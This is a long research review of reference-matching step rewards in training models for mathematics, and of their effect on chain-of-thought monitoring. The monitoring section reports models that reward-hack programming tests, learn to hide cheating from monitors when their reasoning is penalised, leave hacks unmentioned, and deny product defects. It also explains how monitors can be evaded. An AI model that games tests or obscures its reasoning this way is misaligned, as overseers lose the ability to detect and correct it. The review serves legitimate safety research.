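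In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a large, already capable model on long solutions that included checking and backtracking. Training on solutions with wrong answers, or removing words typical of reasoning, made little difference, but shuffling or deleting steps did much more harm. They conclude that the structure of a demonstration matters far more than the content of its steps.

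A model is unlikely to learn correct mathematics from incorrect steps. The model could probably already do the mathematics, and learned from the demonstrations to work at length and check its work. If so, imitation changed how the model organised its work without teaching it any particular derivation. Rewarding it for matching one reference's intermediate results would then reinforce what mattered least in this experiment. It could also discourage checking, which mattered more, because a check adds results that the reference doesn't contain.

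The content of steps does matter when later steps depend on it. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that deleting everything except numbers and symbols from the written working for arithmetic problems had little effect on performance, and infers that the working mainly stores intermediate results. Replacing each number with a special code improved performance on five-digit multiplication but worsened it on another type of problem that required storing larger numbers. These findings support comparing results rather than wording, as *StructReward* does, but they also show that a model can hold the right result in a form that a grader won't recognise.

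*State over Tokens* (2025) offers an explanation that fits both findings. A model computes each piece of text separately and carries its progress forward in the text it has already written. The text can carry that progress even if an English reader would take it to mean something else or nothing at all. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) accordingly warns against reading such text as a record of thinking. Asking a model why a step holds is therefore a weaker test of understanding than asking a pupil, unless the answer also predicts what the model does when the problem changes.

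Models can also copy a step that happens to be true. *From Harm to Help* (2025) examines worked examples placed in a model's prompt. One example split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums of around 18 to make two four-digit numbers as close as possible. The next problem also used the digits 1 to 8 but was about divisibility by 22. The model carried the idea over and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18, without considering what divisibility requires.

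The researchers class this as a failure, and the reasoning does fail, but the conclusion is correct if the number uses each digit from 1 to 8 exactly once. The two sums add up to 36, so their difference is even. The difference is also a multiple of 11, because the number is divisible by 11, and it can't exceed 16, because any four of the digits add up to at least 10 and at most 26. It must therefore be zero. A grader that compares results with a reference would reward the copied step as if the model had derived it.

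### Memorising and generalising

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compares copying with outcome rewards more directly. In one task, a model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in one test. In another task, the model had to navigate city streets. Models trained with an outcome reward coped better with changed rules and unfamiliar images, while fine-tuned models tended to stick to the rules they had practised.

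This resembles the result of the Swedish experiment, in which students given only the answers did better on altered tasks than students given the method. The altered card rule is also a good test of understanding, because the arithmetic stays the same and models lose marks only for treating a king as 10 out of habit. But the outcome-trained models had imitated too, because the researchers had to fine-tune them to produce answers in a stable format before reinforcement learning could work.

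*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) qualifies the contrast. It accepts that reinforcement learning usually generalises better, but notes that small models fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions can match or beat models trained with reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model did. The researchers try to close the remaining gap by filtering the training data. This may work because GRPO already does some filtering, since a model trained with it learns nothing from problems it always or never solves. If better data removes most of the gap, copying is less of an obstacle to understanding than the title of the 2025 paper suggests.

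Neither paper tests reference matching, which is reinforcement learning with a reward for imitation. What the grader compares may affect whether a model trained this way generalises like one trained on outcomes or like one trained on demonstrations. Scoring text similarity rewards the model for writing a particular line, whereas comparing results at least leaves it free to choose how to reach each one.

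In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, models improved on competition problems that were not among the 1,000 training questions, which is some evidence of transfer. The paper also reports that the models planned ahead and checked their work mid-solution, without writing longer solutions overall, which doesn't look like rigid copying. But in *DeepTool* (2026), which used the same reward for code, scores rose on one maths test and fell on another. New competition problems are also a weak test of understanding, because a model can solve many of them with a familiar method. Neither paper took problems that a model could solve and changed them so that the expected steps no longer worked.

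### Imitation as a first stage

Supporters of expected steps can accept much of this and reply that beginners need steps to follow. Beginners learn well from worked examples, at least until they gain skill. Lithner agrees that memorised procedures free up working memory for harder problems, and objects only to their dominance in teaching. He also cites a literature survey that says most recent research describes procedures and understanding as developing together.

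The Swedish experiments don't refute this reply, because no student first imitated a method and then had to construct one for the same kind of task. In the third experiment of *Gaining Mathematical Understanding*, 82 students practised some tasks with a given method and others without one. The order made no difference, but the tasks were different, so the students did not build on a method they had imitated.

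For models, the best evidence is that *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* achieved its highest average score when an outcome reward followed the matching stage. But the outcome reward added only 0.7 points, and the paper doesn't show whether it made the model's knowledge more flexible or only improved its accuracy with the methods it had copied.

Matching can be a useful first stage only if the model still writes a variety of solutions afterwards. An outcome reward reinforces solutions that the model still writes, so if matching has made *t* very rare, the second stage will seldom reward it. The reply is strongest for problems that the model can't solve at all, where there is little variety to lose. It doesn't apply when a developer keeps the step reward until the end of training.

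### How to tell them apart

Researchers could train four copies of a model on the same problems, one with reference matching, one with validity judging, one with an outcome reward, and one with matching followed by an outcome reward. For each test problem, they would write an altered version in which the reference's first step is wrong but its main idea still works, as in the rectangle with a wall. They would then compare how often each copy solves the altered version of a problem it solved in the standard version.

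| | Standard problems solved | Of those, altered versions also solved | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 45 | 50% |
| Model B | 75 | 60 | 80% |

In this invented example, model A would score higher on an ordinary test, although model B has learned more that it can apply elsewhere. If the matching copy behaved like model A and the validity copy like model B, matching would have taught imitation. If both copies applied what they had learned elsewhere equally well, the critics would have to drop this part of their argument.

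As a second check, the researchers would show each copy correct and faulty versions of both the calculus solution and the one using *t*. A model that compares lines with a remembered solution should find mistakes in the calculus version, but it should also object to correct lines such as *A* = 25 − *t*². A model that understands the problem should accept those lines and still catch an error such as *A* = 25 + *t*². Testing only on solutions that follow the reference would not distinguish the two models.

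Explanations need a similar safeguard so that a model can't pass by reciting them. After a model explains that *w* = 10 − *l* holds because half the perimeter is 10, the researchers could change the perimeter to 30 and see whether the model writes *w* = 15 − *l*. They could also give it a problem where the sides don't add up to a fixed number and see whether it drops the step.

The fourth copy would test whether imitation is a stage that leads to understanding. The researchers would measure its share of carried-over problems at the end of matching and several times during the outcome training that follows. If imitation does lead to understanding, that share should rise and end at least as high as in the copy trained on outcomes alone. If accuracy on standard problems rises while the share stays low, the model has only become better at imitating.

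Schools could run a similar experiment. Students would practise the matchstick tasks with or without a given method. Half of each group would get marks for any correct solution, and the other half only for the expected steps. Comparing the two halves on altered tasks a week later would isolate the effect of grading, which Jonsson and his colleagues did not vary.

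## What rewarding expected steps does to chain-of-thought monitoring

Supporters of process supervision argued that rewarding the steps people endorse would make a model's reasoning safer to rely on. Researchers who monitor models have since found that rewards based on the reasoning text can also make it less informative. No published experiment seems to have measured how well a model's reasoning can be monitored before and after training it to match reference steps, so both sides rely on experiments with other rewards.

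### What a monitor reads

A monitor is a person or, more often, a second model that checks another model for misbehaviour. It can read only the model's actions (the commands it sends and the outputs it delivers) or its chain of thought as well. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that models which reason in human language give people a unique opportunity to spot an intention to misbehave. It adds that some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed, and that developers could lose this opportunity through their training decisions.

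Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, measured how much reading the chain of thought helps a monitor catch misbehaviour. They monitored what was then OpenAI's most advanced model while it trained on programming tasks. The model had found two ways of passing the tests without doing the work, and it used them on nearly every kind of task. The monitor, a weaker model called GPT-4o, caught 60% of these cases when it read only the actions and 95% when it also read the chain of thought. The share of its alarms that involved one of the two tricks fell from 81% to 77%, but the monitor was looking for any misbehaviour, so some of the other alarms were probably justified.

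A monitor can fail because the chain of thought leaves out what it needs, or because it can't understand what is there. Baker and colleagues give the example of a model that reasons in French and a monitor that knows only English. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, put a limit on what even a perfect monitor can gain from the text:

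> gain in accuracy ≤ √(2 × information)

The gain is relative to a monitor that sees only the prompt. The information is how much the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the behaviour for someone who already knows the prompt. Suppose a model cheats in half its attempts. A monitor without the chain of thought can only guess, so it is right 50% of the time. If the model writes a certain remark in 80% of the attempts in which it cheats, and never otherwise, a monitor that looks for the remark is right 90% of the time. If the model writes the same text whether or not it cheats, the information and the gain are both zero, however clear and well organised the text is.

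The chain of thought also has to contain information about the behavior the monitor is checking for. Anwar and colleagues prove that a chain of thought can reveal a good deal about a model's output without helping the monitor at all. For example, it might show which variable names a program will use but not whether the program works only on the test cases.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI researchers presented at the ICML conference in 2026, describes a set of tests for how well models can be monitored, based on interventions, on the model's process and on properties of the outcome. The main measure multiplies the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches by the share of good behaviour that it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. The researchers found that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer chains of thought were usually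 easier to monitor.

### How matching could distort the text

A model may learn to write out the approved solution after finding the answer in some other way, like the students who solved a proof quickly and then wrote it out "properly". Suppose it has memorized that the answer to the rectangle problem is 25. *StructReward* gives it no incentive to hide this, because a solution with the single step "I remember that the area is 25" earns the full reward of 1.2125, as does the unexplained "5 times 5 is 25".

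Developers might close this loophole by dividing the number of matches by the number of steps in the reference. The honest solution would then match one of five steps and earn 0.5225, while the same remembered answer placed after five lines of calculus would earn 1.2125. This change makes sense for grading, but it would reward the model for presenting a remembered answer as one it had derived.

A model that works with *t* is under such pressure even without the repair. If it writes out its real solution, it earns 0.5225. If it writes *w* = 10 − *l* and *A* = 10*l* − *l*², then gives the answer 25 without showing that it used *t* to find it, all three results match and it earns 1.2125. The text would look like a calculus solution with some lines missing, and a monitor could not tell that the model had used another method.

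Rewarding matches could also remove signs of doubt and rejected routes, which help a monitor see where a solution may be wrong. Under the text comparison in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, a model that writes "*w* = 10 − *l* (not sure)" instead of the expert's *w* = 10 − *l* gets 0.57, less than the 0.83 for the confident but wrong *w* = 20 − *l*. *StructReward* compares only results, so it ignores such remarks, but it penalises false starts. A model that writes two results with *t*, gives up and then completes the calculus solution has five matches in seven steps and earns about 0.97. If the other seven solutions in its group contain only the calculus, its advantage is −2.65.

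The other danger is that a monitor that has mostly seen the standard path may mistake honest but unusual reasoning for cheating. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheating and clears 95% of honest solutions, which gives a score of 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, on OpenAI's measure. If a fifth of the honest solutions use an unusual method and the monitor clears only half of those but still clears 95% of the rest, it clears 86% of honest solutions overall and its score falls to 0.77. Developers could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more cheating. Rewarding the expected steps would make the problem worse over time if it made other methods rarer, because the monitor would have fewer honest examples of them to learn from. This is a conjecture, since none of the monitoring studies report false alarms separately for common and uncommon methods.

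### The argument for a uniform format

Supporters of matching can reply that mistakes are easier to find when every solution has the same form, because a reader who knows which line to expect will notice if it is missing. Examiners in Bramley's study also agreed more often when a mark scheme allowed only one answer. A monitor reading thousands of solutions may have less trouble with a familiar method than with one it must first work out.

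Anwar and colleagues offer some support for this. A practical monitor, they say, can err in predicting the model's behaviour from its chain of thought or in judging whether that behaviour is bad. They expect mistakes in judgement to account for most of the error in current models, and mention monitors that accepted a misleading justification. If they are right, simplifying the monitor's work should help.

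But a uniform format doesn't require uniform reasoning. A developer can reward a model for numbering its steps and stating a result in each, and both the calculus solution and the one with *t* can satisfy that rule. This already gives a monitor most of the convenience. Matching also rewards particular results, so solutions that the model found in different ways may end up with the same text. The monitor can then read them very easily but can't tell from the text that the model found them differently.

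The argument for uniformity is therefore stronger for questions about correctness than for questions about conduct. A teacher checking whether a derivation is valid hardly needs to know how the student first found it. But a flawless standard derivation doesn't help a developer tell whether a model derived the answer or found it in a file it wasn't supposed to open.

### Penalising a model for what it writes

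In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues tested the effect of including a monitor's verdict in the reward. They used a less advanced model and programming tasks on which it could cheat in a way the researchers could detect automatically. They rewarded one copy of the model for passing the tests and another for passing them without triggering a monitor that read its chain of thought.

The first copy learned to cheat, and its chain of thought showed this openly. Halfway through training, the monitor caught nearly every case. The second copy cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, so it was the better model by the usual measures. But it still cheated fairly often, and the monitor caught almost none of it because its chain of thought read like an ordinary attempt at the task.

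At first, the penalty only helped. About a quarter of the way through training, solutions that cheated and still got past the monitor began to become much more common. The researchers could see this only because they had an independent way to detect cheating. A developer without one would have seen a model that scored better and triggered fewer alarms. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against putting strong pressure on the chain of thought, even if the model performs somewhat worse or costs more to run. They call this sacrifice a monitorability tax.

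Google has reported a similar effect in the safety document for its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The document describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's thoughts. During training, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with it became 61% less frequent in the thoughts. The share of hacks left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without visible thoughts, which suggests that the pressure on the thoughts caused the change.

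Baker and colleagues class their penalty as a form of process supervision, and say that it complicates the traditional view that process supervision is the safer choice. Their penalty targeted text that revealed misbehaviour, whereas a matching reward discourages an admission only in the way it discourages anything else that the reference doesn't contain. Under *StructReward*, an admission that takes up one numbered step beside five matching ones lowers the reward from 1.21 to 1.07, and an admission outside the numbered steps doesn't lower it. The effect should be weaker than in either of these experiments, though GRPO can magnify even a small difference in reward.

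### When a reward on the text does damage

Some researchers have put pressure on a model's reasoning during training and found that it stayed easy to read. In 2026, other researchers proposed an explanation involving two rewards, one for the written reasoning and one for the answer. The rewards conflict if no text can both score well and truthfully describe the reasoning the model needs to earn the answer reward. The text then becomes less truthful. Penalising all mention of cheating has this effect when the tests reward cheating.

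Other rewards on the text should be harmless. A model that has to write in capital letters can still describe whatever it is doing. A reward for sound steps may even help, because sound steps are more likely to lead to the right answer, so it favours the same reasoning as the reward for the right answer.

The researchers trained models with different pairs of rewards on two tasks, one about hidden flaws in code and the other about tracking a series of coin flips. Monitorability fell sharply when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they didn't. In the coin task, a length penalty counted as a conflicting reward because the model switched to abbreviations that a reader couldn't interpret with certainty. Models also found it much harder to learn under conflicting rewards, which may be why some earlier experiments found no harm.

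Applied to reference matching, this account gives different predictions for different problems, even if the reward is the same.

| How the model can get the right answer | Text that matches a calculus reference | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| With calculus, its usual method | Describes what the model did | None, or an improvement |
| With *t* or with calculus | Describes what the model did, once it has switched to calculus | None, but the model uses *t* less |
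| Only with *t* | Some lines of calculus, then an answer found with *t* | Harm |
| Only from memory | Some lines of calculus, then a remembered answer | Harm |

Matching should therefore damage monitoring mainly on problems where the model can't carry out the reference's method but can reach the answer another way. It should narrow the range of methods mostly on problems that the model already solves reliably. A developer could therefore see the model use fewer methods on easy problems and write less faithful chains of thought on hard ones.

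Validity judging would remove the conflict in the third row, because the lines with *t* earn full credit. The conflict in the fourth row would remain, because a model that remembers the answer can still earn more by surrounding it with valid steps than by admitting that it remembers. This case may be common, because Mang and colleagues' model often seemed able to produce the right answer without its written reasoning.

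The account assumes that a model's reasoning is transparent before training, and that the model has to do the important part of its thinking in the text. The researchers also built their tasks so that the rewards clearly conflicted or clearly didn't. A set of maths problems will contain a mixture, and nobody can tell in advance which problems a model could solve only by another route. But researchers could estimate this by prompting the untrained model to use the reference's method and counting how often it succeeds. If the account is right, monitorability should fall most on problems that the model rarely solves with this prompt but usually solves without it.

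### When nobody scores the reasoning

Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might keep some of the benefits of process supervision by applying it to only part of the chain of thought. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* does something like this by leaving the model's monologue unscored, so doubts and abandoned ideas there don't directly lower its reward. A monitor that reads the monologue should therefore see more of the model's real reasoning than one that reads only the scored steps.

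However, a model's chain of thought can become less revealing even when the grader sees only the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2026 ICLR conference paper, identifies two ways this can happen. A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may start to make its reasoning look safe too. In addition, what a model has already written influences what it writes next, so safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, and training reinforces both. The paper proposes two changes to training that gave a better combination of monitorability and performance than the usual procedure.

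Both effects could occur in the monologues of *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*. The same model writes the monologue and the step, so the expert's tidy style might spread from one to the other. The second effect follows from how GRPO works, because the advantage applies to everything the model wrote in that attempt. Suppose a monologue that goes straight to calculus leads to the expert's step 90% of the time, and one that tries *t* before turning to calculus does so 60% of the time. In the remaining cases the model commits to the opening with *t*, which earns 0.35. The average rewards are:

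> straight to calculus: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.35 ≈ 0.94
>
> *t* first: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.74

Training would make the exploratory monologue less common even though the program never reads it. This wouldn't necessarily make the monologue dishonest, because the model may have stopped exploring. It would be more troubling if the model kept exploring without writing it down, and we can't tell from the reward figures alone which has happened. The method's developers didn't test whether a monitor could use what their models wrote.

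Anwar and colleagues also found that a chain of thought can become less revealing even when the reward doesn't depend on it. In one of their examples, where the reward did include a monitor's verdict, a model had to work out how much of a melting snowball was left. Its working looked like a real attempt but reached the wrong answer, one half. The model then submitted an unrelated answer that exploited a fault in the grader. The monitor read only the working and judged the attempt genuine. Comparing intermediate results with a reference could lead to the same mistake if the comparison left out the final answer. *StructReward* is better protected because its step score counts only when the answer is right, but a fault in the answer checker would defeat that protection.

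Some results with outcome rewards are encouraging. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that training with automatically checked answers can make a model easier to monitor, even when that isn't the goal. The gains were negligible when the training tasks were extremely hard and larger when they were of medium difficulty. Letting the model write at greater length sometimes reduced the gains, even though it improved performance. After training, monitorability was consistently lower on harder tasks.

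The paper also looks at attention, a measure of which earlier text a model draws on as it writes. In more monitorable models, both the reasoning and the answer drew more on the prompt, but the answer often drew less on the reasoning. Reasoning can therefore help a monitor without being the main source of the answer. The reasoning and the answer may agree because both depend on the same features of the problem.

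Any future test of matching would need to account for these gains. If monitorability improved in a model trained on both matching and outcome rewards, the outcome reward might be the cause. To check, the test would need a second copy of the model trained on outcome rewards alone.

### Rewarding informative reasoning without a reference

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, use a reward that acts on the chain of thought but prescribes neither its content nor its form. The model writes several chains of thought for the same prompt, each followed by an output. A program then calculates how well each chain of thought predicts its own output compared with the others in the group:

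> score = log *p*(output | its own chain of thought) − log(average *p*(output | each chain of thought in the group))

Here *p* is the probability the model itself assigns to the output, and the program divides the score by the output's length. The reward needs no reference solution, labels or monitor. The researchers also penalise the model for changing what it tends to do after a given chain of thought, so that it can't easily raise its score by giving words new meanings.

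This reward treats unusual reasoning quite differently from matching. Suppose a model writes up seven solutions to the rectangle problem with calculus and one with *t*. Each write-up has a probability of 0.6 after a chain of thought that uses its own method and 0.04 after one that uses the other. Before the division by length, the scores are:

> with *t*: log(0.6 / 0.11) ≈ 1.70
>
> calculus: log(0.6 / 0.53) ≈ 0.12

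The rare method scores higher because its chain of thought is more informative about what comes next. In their main experiments, Anwar and colleagues cap the scores in each group at the 75th percentile, so that training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. In this example the cap is 0.12, which gives all eight solutions the same score, so the update doesn't affect the method with *t*.

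If the output is only the number 25, every chain of thought predicts it about equally well, so the score gives little information about the solution. The score also doesn't measure correctness, so a developer who wants sound reasoning would still need another reward.

The researchers first tested whether their method could repair damaged reasoning. In one experiment, they started with a seven-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks without revealing it. For comparison, they trained other copies with a reward that only made the chain of thought about as long as their method did.

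| Model | Cheats | Solves the task properly | Cheating that the monitor catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for length | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Reward for informative reasoning | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%, mostly because there was less cheating. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the cases that remained. Length explains little of the improvement. In another experiment, a customer-service model had learned to deny product defects and to be less open about its reasons. Training reduced its denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the cases with a defect, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5% before training.

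The researchers also repaired a model that they had trained to reason briefly. This experiment is the most relevant to a matching reward with a length penalty, such as the one Palandye and colleagues used. A judge model gave each chain of thought two ratings from 0 to 4, one for coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning it contained) and one for legibility (how easily a person could follow it), and the researchers took the geometric mean of the two. A clear text with half the reasoning missing might get 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage, which gives √8, or about 2.8.

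Shortening the reasoning lowered the average on a set of hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. The repair recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss. The losses were modest and came from a penalty on length, not from matching. They suggest that developers who use short model solutions as references should check whether the model starts to leave out reasoning that a monitor needs.

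The method also improved monitoring when the model's reasoning had not been damaged first. On three sets of harmful requests, a monitor read part of the model's chain of thought and predicted whether the model's response would be safe. The monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on one set and by a little over five percentage points on each of the other two. The chains of thought became slightly shorter.

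Anwar and colleagues conclude that developers should treat monitorability as something they can train for. This weakens the view that any reward on the chain of thought must do harm, and supporters of step rewards could reasonably cite it. It doesn't specifically support matching, because their reward compares the model's reasoning with the model's own output instead of someone else's solution. They also say that their method targets missing information and doesn't ensure that people can understand the text. They don't yet know how well the gains survive further training.

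### Models that need less written reasoning

The harm that matching can do also depends on the model's abilities. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) studies two of them: how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought, and how well it can shape its chain of thought on request (controllability).

Both abilities make it easier for a model to write reasoning that has little to do with its answer. A model that can find 25 without writing anything can fill the chain of thought with whatever earns the most reward, whereas one that needs its working to solve the rectangle problem can't freely replace it. If the reward is for matching the reference solution, the model will write that solution.

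OpenAI found that models that predict ordinary text better after pretraining also reason better without a chain of thought, as do models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

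Until recently, models had little control over their reasoning. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* tested whether models could solve a problem while following a rule about their text, such as discussing genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such rules in 2.7% of its chains of thought and 61.9% of its final outputs. Larger models had more control, but control fell with more reinforcement learning, in contrast to the increases OpenAI reported in November. The effect may depend on the rewards and tasks developers use.

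The low figure is somewhat reassuring about matching, because a model that can barely avoid one word in its reasoning when asked probably can't easily keep up a false account of how it solved a problem. But the test measures whether a model follows an instruction it has just received, while a matching reward can shape the text gradually over thousands of updates. Baker and colleagues' model learned to write misleading reasoning through gradual training, without being told to.

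Newer models are already harder to monitor. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for Astra, which reports lower monitorability than in earlier models on the company's standard tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise says that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Neither attributes the decline to reference matching. But the experiments with *StructReward* and *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* used models with two to eight billion parameters. Even if the chain of thought of a model that size stayed informative under matching, a much more capable model's might not.

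Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's monitorability datasets in April, together with the code for its main measure, so researchers wouldn't have to build a test from scratch. Anyone who trains models by reference matching could run these tests on copies from before and after training, and on a copy trained with an outcome reward. Testing models of several sizes would show whether any gap grows with size, in which case results from small models would understate the risk.

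## Whether graders can credit valid alternatives

If graders gave every valid alternative full credit, step rewards would no longer favour the reference solution's method. Exam boards ask their markers to do this, and researchers have tried several ways to make programs and judge models do the same. Some of these methods clearly help, but hardly anyone has measured how often graders reject valid alternatives. More generous graders also accept more mistakes.

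### What exam boards ask of markers

Exam candidates in Scotland may use any mathematically correct method unless a particular one is specified or excluded, according to SQA's *Mathematics Marking Guidance* (2024). Markers usually work with two schemes. The illustrative scheme covers methods that markers often see, and the generic scheme gives the reason for each mark. Markers normally follow the first and turn to the second only when a candidate has used a method that the first doesn't cover. For the rectangle problem, the two might look like this:

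| Mark | Illustrative scheme | Generic scheme | Solution with *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *A* = 10*l* − *l*² | Writes the area in terms of one unknown | *A* = 25 − *t*² |
| 2 | 10 − 2*l* = 0, so *l* = 5 | Uses a valid method to find the maximum | *t*² ≥ 0, so *A* ≤ 25 |
| 3 | *A* = 25 | States the largest area | *A* = 25 |

Routine scripts stay quick to mark, and the solution with *t* can still earn all three marks as long as the marker recognises it as a valid alternative.

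SQA markers also award the mark for the better strategy when a candidate tries different valid ones without saying which answer is final. A candidate who starts with *t*, gives up and then completes the calculus solution loses no marks, whereas *StructReward* would lower the score for the unmatched steps.

AQA went further with a question that had no single right answer, asking students to estimate how much water the people of a small town drink in a month. Markers accepted anything from 1 to 10 litres per person per day and any population from 1,000 to 100,000, as long as students stated their assumptions. For a 30-day month, acceptable answers ranged from 30,000 to 30 million litres. Three of the five marks were for sensible assumptions, one was for combining them and one was for the result. In the 2017 exam, 65% of students earned all five.

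Neither board gives figures for how reliably its markers credit unusual methods, and published evidence on this seems to be scarce. Bramley found that examiners agreed less when they had to find creditworthy points in a student's own wording, but didn't examine unusual methods separately. Agreement also doesn't prove that the marking is correct, because two markers can make the same mistake. A board could test its markers directly by adding valid but unusual solutions to the scripts they receive and checking the marks they give.

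### Storing several reference solutions

A program that compares results can't switch to a generic scheme, but developers can store a second reference and score each solution against the one it matches better. In the group with five solutions that use calculus, two that use *t* and one that is wrong, adding a reference that uses *t* would give all seven correct solutions a reward of 1.2125 under *StructReward*'s formula. Each would then get an advantage of +0.38, the same as with an outcome reward.

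A third method still loses credit. Suppose one of the two students using *t* instead notices that (*l* + *w*)² − 4*lw* = (*l* − *w*)² and writes:

1. 100 − 4*A* = (*l* − *w*)²
2. *A* ≤ 25
3. *A* = 25

This proof is shorter than either reference. Two of its three results match the reference that uses *t*, so it earns 0.925. Its advantage is −0.31, compared with +0.48 for the other correct solutions.

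*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* shows how much work extra references take. For its 283 graduate-level problems, experts looked for alternative solutions and asked leading AI models for ideas. They kept only solutions they had verified as correct and substantially different from the first. This produced a second solution for 72 problems and a third for 14. In engineering, 34 of 111 problems have a second solution, compared with 1 of 30 in mathematics.

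Yang and colleagues studied 80 competition mathematics problems for which humans had found 217 strategies, an average of 2.7 per problem. AI models then found 50 more. A developer who wrote three reference solutions for each problem would still miss some strategies.

The choice of reference can change the score of a correct solution. In one problem from the benchmark, two masses rotate about a point, and the task is to find their angular momentum. One reference solution adds up the contribution of each mass. The other uses the inertia tensor, an array of numbers that describes how mass is distributed around the point. A correct solution by GPT-5.4, working with an image generator, was closest to the first reference and scored 0.65. A correct solution by Gemini 3.1 Pro was closest to the second and scored 0.70. With only one of these references, at least one of the models would have scored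 lower. Neither solution scored close to 1 even against its closest reference, so using several references reduces the penalty for differing from a stored solution but doesn't remove it.

### Using a reference without requiring a match

A judge model can use a reference to understand a problem and still accept other ways of solving it. In *SPARE*, Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych have a model compare each step of a solution with whatever helps to check it, which may be one or more reference steps, a sentence in the question or another step of the same solution. The model explains the comparison and then labels the step right or wrong. For example, it can accept *A* = 25 − *t*² because this follows from *l* = 5 + *t* and *w* = 5 − *t*, even though the reference solution uses calculus and has no similar step.

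The researchers compared these labels with human ones for a small set of solutions. They did the same for labels from sampled continuations, which depend on whether the model can still reach the right answer from a given step. On competition problems, the two methods were almost equally accurate (76.2% for *SPARE* and 76.4% for continuations) but made different mistakes.

| Steps to be checked | Method | Correct steps recognised | Wrong steps caught |
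|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable with a single other step | *SPARE* | 84% | 70% |
| Comparable with a single other step | Continuations | 67% | 85% |
| Only comparable with several other steps | *SPARE* | 81% | 67% |
| Only comparable with several other steps | Continuations | 51% | 87% |

*SPARE* was much better at recognising correct steps, especially those that didn't neatly match one reference step. This is encouraging for valid alternatives, but many of these steps probably just merged or split steps of the reference. Rizvi and colleagues say their method doesn't penalise alternative solutions, but they didn't test this separately.

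In *CLIFF* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the judge writes its own reference. The judge is a teacher model that solves the problem, and a program checks its answer. If the answer is wrong, training on that problem falls back on the outcome reward. If it is right, the teacher uses its solution to find the first real mistake in each of the trained model's responses. The prompt forbids the teacher to flag "a different-but-valid approach", an equivalent expression or a failed attempt that the model later corrects. The teacher must accept any step it is unsure about.

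Where the first mistake occurs matters most in attempts that fail. Suppose six of eight solutions to the rectangle problem are right, and one of the failures starts correctly with *l* = 5 + *t* and *w* = 5 − *t* but then mistakenly writes *A* = 25 + *t*². An outcome reward gives the whole attempt an advantage of −1.73. *CLIFF* gives the correct opening 0 and the rest −1.73, before a small adjustment that keeps the average at zero. This could help the model keep using an alternative method while it is still bad at carrying it out.

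The method improved a model with four billion parameters more than the teacher's overall verdict did. The ranges cover three different teachers.

| Training | Average on four maths tests |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 61.7 |
| Teacher's verdict on the whole solution | 61.2 to 62.4 |
| First mistake located, teacher's solution checked | 63.7 to 65.7 |
| First mistake located, teacher's solution unchecked | 62.4 to 64.9 |

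How often these teachers reject a good solution is harder to tell. Han and colleagues tested them on 50 solutions that the answer checker had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. With a correct reference, the teachers agreed with the checker on 91 to 93 of the 100, and all the disagreements went in the same direction. The researchers write that the teachers rarely reject a correct solution, which would mean that they wrongly accepted 7 to 9 of the faulty ones. But the researchers also attribute some of the disagreements to the checker accepting lucky guesses, which would mean that the teachers had rejected solutions with right answers.

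Another test supports this second reading. When the researchers deliberately supplied a wrong reference, disagreements of the same kind rose to 44 out of 50 for one teacher, as expected if it was comparing answers with the reference. The teachers therefore probably rejected 14% to 18% of the solutions with right answers even when the reference was correct.

Some of these rejections were no doubt justified. One student, counting the three-digit numbers with an odd number of even digits, found 325 with one even digit and 125 with three, for a total of 450. The correct counts are 350 and 100, which also add up to 450. The teacher noticed the mistakes, but a checker that compares only final answers could not have. However, nobody has reported how many of the rejected solutions were sound and merely unusual.

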